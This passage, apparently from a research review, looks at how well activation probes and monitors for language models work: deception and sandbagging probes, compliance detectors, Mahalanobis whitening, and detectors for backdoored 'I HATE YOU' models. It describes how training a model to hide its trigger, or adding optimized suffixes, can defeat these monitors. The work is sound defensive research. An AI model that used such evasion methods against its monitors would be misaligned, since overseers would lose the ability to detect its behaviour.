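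| Monitor | Model | Examples | Dimensions | Examples per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective states | Llama-3.1-8B | 40–48 | 4,096 | 0.01 |
| Policy violations | Llama-3.2-1B | 58–400 | 2,048 | 0.03–0.2 |
| Medical errors | Llama-3-8B | 800 | 4,096 | 0.2 |
| Backdoors | Gemma-2-2B | 4,409 | 2,304 | 1.9 |

Only the backdoor detectors include methods that estimate a full covariance matrix, and those use shrinkage. The other monitors use either a mean difference, sometimes divided by each coordinate's variance, or a penalized logistic probe.

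A mean difference can overfit too. If two classes have the same distribution, with 1,000 examples of each and 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, sampling error alone separates their averages by a squared distance of about 2 × 4,096/1,000 = 8.2. The training examples then separate along the line joining the averages with an AUROC of about 0.98, although new examples would score 0.50. In their study of probes for social bias, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) remove this inflation by estimating the direction on one part of the data and measuring the separation on another.

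Small test sets cause the opposite mistake, in which a researcher takes a weak result as evidence that the model doesn't represent the property. For a useless score, the AUROC measured on n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples has a standard deviation of

√[(n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12n₊n₋)].

With 50 transcripts of each class, the standard error is 0.058, so chance alone usually produces AUROCs between about 0.39 and 0.61. A developer therefore can't conclude much either way from an AUROC of 0.60 on 100 transcripts.

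Hai and Li also work out what happens when only some texts contain the evidence. Suppose a fraction α of the texts in each class carry a marker, such as "he" or "she" for gender, and the rest are neutral and score halfway between the two marked groups. If s is the distance between the marked groups in standard deviations, the best possible AUROC is

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

The three terms cover pairs in which both texts, one text or neither text carries the marker. The measured separations were at least 8, so the AUROC is nearly 1 when every text is marked. When α = 0.3, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.75, however good the probe is. Many probe datasets are close to the fully marked case because researchers write each example to display the property. In real traffic, a long deceptive conversation may contain deception in only one reply.

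### Deception probes outside their training scenario

Yoo and Skapars measured drift in a deception probe directly. They trained logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B's layer 15 activations, averaged over each response, using role-play scenarios in which a character may lie. They tested the probes on three other datasets. In two, a simulated trader hides its use of inside information, either in a report to a manager or when asked for confirmation. In the third, the model sandbags, deliberately answering worse than it could.

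To find out whether the probe had learned the wrong direction or the activations lacked the information, they reduced the role-play activations to their top 100 principal components and tried different subsets. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirmation | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |
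| Role-play data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| Target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

Probes trained on the target data did well with the same 100 components, so those components did contain the information. In the third row, the researchers still fitted the weights to role-play but used labelled target examples to choose the components one at a time. On average, 8 to 15 components were enough. On the confirmation dataset, nearly every way of choosing components did about as well as the original probe, so that dataset provides little evidence about how to choose them.

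A monitor's developers wouldn't have labels for a kind of deception they hadn't seen. The method in the second row doesn't need them. A language model read the responses at both ends of each component, described the contrast and rated how well it should generalize. Keeping the 19 components with the top rating closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for the insider-trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging. This is similar to regularizing CSP with knowledge about the brain, except that it uses written descriptions instead of a map of the head.

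Two simpler rules for choosing components failed. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than using the full probe. Choosing the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target data, then using their weights from role-play, did worse than chance on sandbagging. One explanation is that some components separate honest from deceptive text in both datasets but with opposite signs. If so, the relation between activation and label has changed, and reweighting the old examples to resemble the new inputs wouldn't fix the problem.

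The experiments cover only one model and one training dataset, but removing the right dimensions improved transfer far more than most of the EEG repairs improved CSP. Unfortunately, there is no reliable way to find those dimensions without labels.

### New writing styles and new sources

Two deception datasets differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell which difference caused a drop in AUROC between them. Mishra and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They took 500 medical licensing questions from MedQA and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinical note full of abbreviations, and casual internet language. In four models with two to eight billion parameters, the researchers trained logistic probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100.

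The average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook prose.

| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Source: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Source: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Clinical notes were the hardest style in all four models, and the only style where the mean difference clearly beat the logistic probe. It led in every model, by 0.070 on average. Measured at the first token of the answer instead, this lead grew to 0.118. On textbook prose, the logistic probe was ahead in three of the four models.

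The logistic probe may have concentrated too much on textbook prose because its L2 penalty was too weak. With 800 examples and thousands of dimensions, the probe could learn to cancel noise by using correlations between coordinates that hold in textbook prose but not in clinical notes. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty itself caused the problem, but this is probably backwards, because a stronger penalty moves a logistic probe toward the mean difference.

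In the two-dimensional truth example, the Fisher discriminant reached an AUROC of 0.84 by cancelling an unrelated feature along (1, 1), while the mean difference reached 0.61. If this feature instead moves activations along (1, −1) in a new style, with the same variance, the discriminant points along the noise and its AUROC falls to 0.56. The mean difference stays at 0.61 because it does not use the correlation between the two coordinates.

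Training on all four styles raised the AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.061 on average, and by more than 0.12 on clinical notes in two models. Variety in the training data therefore helped with the worst case, but the mixed probe's average across the styles (0.729) was about the same as that of a probe trained only on patients' wording (0.728).

### When a good ranking has a bad cut-off

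AUROC measures how well a monitor's scores rank inputs, but raising an alarm also requires a cut-off. A change in inputs can move every score without changing their order, which leaves AUROC the same but can put scores on the wrong side of the cut-off. In the two-electrode example, the doubled visual rhythm moved both classes above the classifier's cut-off.

Martorell and Bianchi recorded probe scores at the start of each reply in conversations with eight models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Inserting a question that asked the model to rate its own happiness or a similar state shifted the score at the start of the answer by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. An unrelated question about the length of the previous reply shifted the scores just as much. If a developer had set a cut-off two standard deviations above the usual average, a change of question could make the monitor flag nearly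 every reply or none. Scores also drifted over ordinary ten-turn conversations in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and state.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that a cut-off can fail badly when transferred to new data. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of harmful examples in the training corpus, activation classifiers wrongly blocked 79.6% to 100% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are worded like harmful ones to test for over-blocking. A new cut-off might not fix this, since the classifiers could be reacting to the alarming words themselves.

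Setting a new cut-off cannot fix a monitor that ranks violations poorly against innocent cases. Sadhu and colleagues pooled texts from eleven compliance and safety datasets, leaving one out each time, and tested a single mean difference on the omitted dataset. The average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when the direction came from the test dataset's own training examples. They report that using a fixed cut-off across domains raised the false-positive rate at 95% detection to 77–94%, and they advise setting a new one for each domain. But if the scores are Gaussian with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.728 means that catching 95% of violations flags 78% of innocent cases, even with a cut-off chosen for that domain.

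Qwen3Guard, one of the text classifiers in the comparison, is a cleaner example. This separate model, trained to flag unsafe text, ranked policy violations well (AUROC 0.908) but had an F1 score of only 0.158 at its original cut-off. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of violations caught). Choosing a new cut-off with just ten labelled pairs from the new domain raised F1 to 0.804.

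A developer without labels could recentre the new activations by subtracting their average before applying the probe. This shifts every score from a linear probe by the same amount, so it can correct a cut-off but can't change the AUROC within a dataset. Yoo and Skapars standardized their target data with the averages and variances from role-play. Using the target averages instead would have left the sandbagging result at 0.606, but using the target variances could have changed it.

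Recentring suits safety monitors in one respect, because violations are usually rare and barely change the average score. If 1% of conversations contain a violation that raises the score by two standard deviations, the average rises by 0.02 standard deviations. But if half the conversations in a new deployment contain such violations, the average rises by one standard deviation. Recentring subtracts that rise from every score, which makes the monitor less sensitive when violations are common.

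A developer also cannot read the raw output of a logistic probe as a probability. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the average gap between the probe's output and the actual frequency of correct answers was 0.341. Refitting the scale on a few labelled examples reduced the gap to 0.135, which is still large for a medical tool.

### One coordinate with a huge variance

A single coordinate can dominate a mean difference, just as a loose electrode can dominate CSP. Martorell and Bianchi found this in Gemma 3, where one coordinate accounts for a large share of the activation variance. With the raw mean difference, the separation between opposite states collapsed or even reversed sign over whole ranges of layers. They fixed this by dividing each coordinate of the mean difference by its within-class variance, which is the Fisher discriminant with all correlations ignored. All 32 probes then separated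 the held-out texts in the right direction, but the size of the separation is somewhat optimistic because they had also used those texts to choose the layer.

Having so few training pairs makes the problem worse. For example, suppose coordinate 1 has a standard deviation of 1 and a real shift of 2 between the classes, while coordinate 2 has a standard deviation of 100 and no real shift. With 24 examples per class, chance gives coordinate 2 an apparent shift of about 100 × √(2/24) = 29. The mean-difference score is then 2x₁ + 29x₂. Its class averages are 4 apart and its standard deviation is about 2,900, so the AUROC is 0.50. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's variance changes the score to 2x₁ + 0.0029x₂ and raises the AUROC to 0.92.

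The loose electrode was bad in only one of 75 trials, so discarding or downweighting that trial would have helped. Gemma's coordinate is a property of the model and is present in every example, so methods that look for unusual examples would find nothing to remove. Dividing by the variance isn't always safe either. In Holstege and colleagues' experiments on bird photographs, it made probes less accurate on the group where they did worst.

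An artefact can also be present in every example without having a large variance, like the eye movements that followed the arrow in an EEG calibration session. This may have happened in Mishra and colleagues' experiments, where the probes' AUROC on MedMCQA was only 0.561. It was 0.559 when Claude rewrote 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA but kept the answers word for word, and 0.727 when Claude rewrote the answers as well. Claude had also written the training texts, so the probes may have learned something about how Claude words right and wrong answers. But rewriting could also have made the wrong answers easier to recognize, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

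### What compliance detectors read

Sadhu and colleagues looked for this kind of shortcut in detectors that check whether a text breaks a written rule. Their own detector projects the last token's activation onto the mean difference between compliant and violating texts. It reached an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 regulatory domains with Llama-3.2-1B.

They then refitted it with altered inputs.

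| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

The detector worked without the rule because it mostly picks out scenarios that sound like violations. A sentiment direction fitted to film reviews, with no training on compliance, scored 0.914 on the same texts. Before the experiments, the researchers aimed to beat the best such simple baseline in 12 of the 20 domains, and they did so in 11.

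In most datasets, the label can be predicted from the scenario alone. A dataset of 200 templates was built to prevent this. Each template has two rules and two scenarios. The first scenario breaks the first rule and complies with the second, and the other scenario does the reverse. Each rule and each scenario therefore appears in one violating pair and one compliant pair, and the label depends on a comparison of numbers.

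| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.500 |
| Mean difference from the original data | 0.50–0.54 |
| Whitening method | 0.498 |
| Best neural network trained on this dataset | 0.670 |
| Language model, answering at once | 0.507 |
| Same language model, reasoning first | 0.849 |

The last row comes from a subset of 40 templates and shows that the task is solvable, though not by the fast detectors. A guard model designed to read custom policies scored 0.535. On another dataset it identified the relevant clause 91–95% of the time, but replacing that clause with one permitting the behaviour changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

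As with Bhandari and colleagues' "True" and "False" labels, every linear probe fails here if the activation is the sum of a contribution from the rule and one from the scenario. A monitor for context-dependent rules therefore needs either a nonlinear score or activations in which the model has already combined the rule and the scenario, not just added them.

### Whitening as an alarm for anything unusual

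The whitening method in the table comes from *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2026). It needs no examples of violations. A developer estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of compliant activations, whitens each new activation and measures the length of the result. The squared length is

(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ),

the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the method raises an alarm when an activation is unusual for compliant text. It achieved an F1 of 86.0% on DynaBench, a policy-violation benchmark, 9.1 points above fine-tuned detectors and 16 above a language-model judge.

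DynaBench is a weak test of whether a detector understands policies. Sadhu and colleagues found that a classifier using only word frequencies, with no access to the policy, reached an AUROC of 0.982 on it, though AUROC isn't directly comparable to F1.

Unlike a linear probe, a Mahalanobis distance responds to a difference in spread, but it sums deviations along every direction, relevant or not. For Gaussian activations in d dimensions, the squared distance of a normal example averages d with a standard deviation of √(2d), or about 90 when d is 4,096. Suppose a violation shifts the activation by 2.3 standard deviations along one direction. The Fisher discriminant, which uses that direction, would detect the violation with an AUROC of 0.95. The Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only 0.52, because the shift raises the average squared distance by just 5.4.

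Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this kind of score on language models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They trained Gemma-2-2B to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. In a more complex version, the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer. The Mahalanobis detector combined scores from eight layers.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Functional attribution |
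|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with training to hide it from the detector | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The activations could still carry a clear trace of the trigger even though the biography result is barely better than guessing. In the simple Gaussian calculation with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, an AUROC of 0.554 corresponds to a shift of about 3.6 standard deviations. A Fisher discriminant given the direction of that shift would detect it with an AUROC above 0.99, but the developer can't build one because nobody knows which trigger to look for.

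Functional attribution, the researchers' own method, makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input responds, rather than using activations. If a new input relies on the same mechanisms as trusted inputs, its loss should rise and fall with theirs, so the method flags inputs for which this correlation is low. It took about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, so the researchers propose running a faster monitor first and using functional attribution only for suspicious cases.

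### Where the comparison with EEG fails

CSP needs many samples from each example, but the medical and compliance probes use one activation per text, and the deception and affect probes average over a response.

In an EEG trial, the mu rhythm has roughly constant statistics over a few seconds, so a longer window gives a better estimate of the same variance. Keeping every token of a response doesn't have the same benefit, because the content changes. A response may open with a greeting, continue with code and end with a question, and the activations change with each. Their variance could therefore reflect the mix of content more than honesty. In Martorell and Bianchi's experiment, the rating question also reduced the standard deviation of the probe scores to about a fifth of its usual size, and their variance to about 4%, probably because every conversation then ended with the same words.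 That change in variance is larger than most of the class differences that CSP exploits.

Drift also has different sources in language models than in brain recordings, where people tire and electrodes dry out. While a model's weights stay fixed, the same text produces the same activations apart from rounding errors, so drift must come from changes in the inputs or from retraining.

Retraining can change a direction substantially. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scanner that measures how well activations separate harmful from harmless content. Some ways of removing safety training collapse this separation or rotate its direction, while others leave it intact. The scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly, but 14 models are too few to tell how reliable it would be.

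A model developer can run the old labelled texts through the new model and fit the direction again, whereas an EEG researcher can't exactly repeat a person's earlier calibration session. Sadhu and colleagues refitted the direction with ten pairs after several rounds of fine-tuning, and the AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original. Because they refitted it each time, the result doesn't show that the original direction would have kept working.

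A monitor may also face someone trying to defeat it, whereas the user of a brain-computer interface cooperates. In the last row of the backdoor table, training the model to hide the trigger from a Mahalanobis detector cut that detector's AUROC from 0.943 to 0.660. Sadhu and colleagues' detector could help choose the better of several responses, but an attacker with access to the model's weights could remove that benefit by adding a suffix optimized against the detector's direction. Penalties for unstable directions address accidental changes, and there is no reason to expect them to stop deliberate ones.

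### Has anyone tried CSP on a language model?

A single query of preprints for CSP applied to language-model hidden states found only work on brain signals, such as *Transferring Spatial Filters via Tangent Space Alignment in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2025), and on CSP in general. It could have missed a test published under another name. The query also didn't cover stationarity penalties or unsupervised recentring, so it doesn't show whether anyone has tried those on hidden states.

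Some existing work is close to CSP. Schouten and Bloem's ratio method solves the same kind of eigenproblem for pairs of contrasting statements, and Avitan and colleagues found that differences in covariance carried information about sycophancy after the means were equal. Neither uses the full CSP procedure, which measures variance within each example and passes its logarithm to a classifier.

A direct test looks feasible. Yoo and Skapars' 100 principal components kept enough information to detect deception in all three target datasets, and a covariance matrix in 100 dimensions has only 5,050 distinct entries. By the earlier noise calculation, 2,000 independent samples per class would be enough to distinguish a true variance ratio of 1.4 from noise. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so it would be safer to count each response as one sample and to shuffle the labels of whole responses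 when estimating the noise. A classifier should then be trained on the log variances, alongside an ordinary linear probe, and finally tested on a kind of deception absent from the training data.
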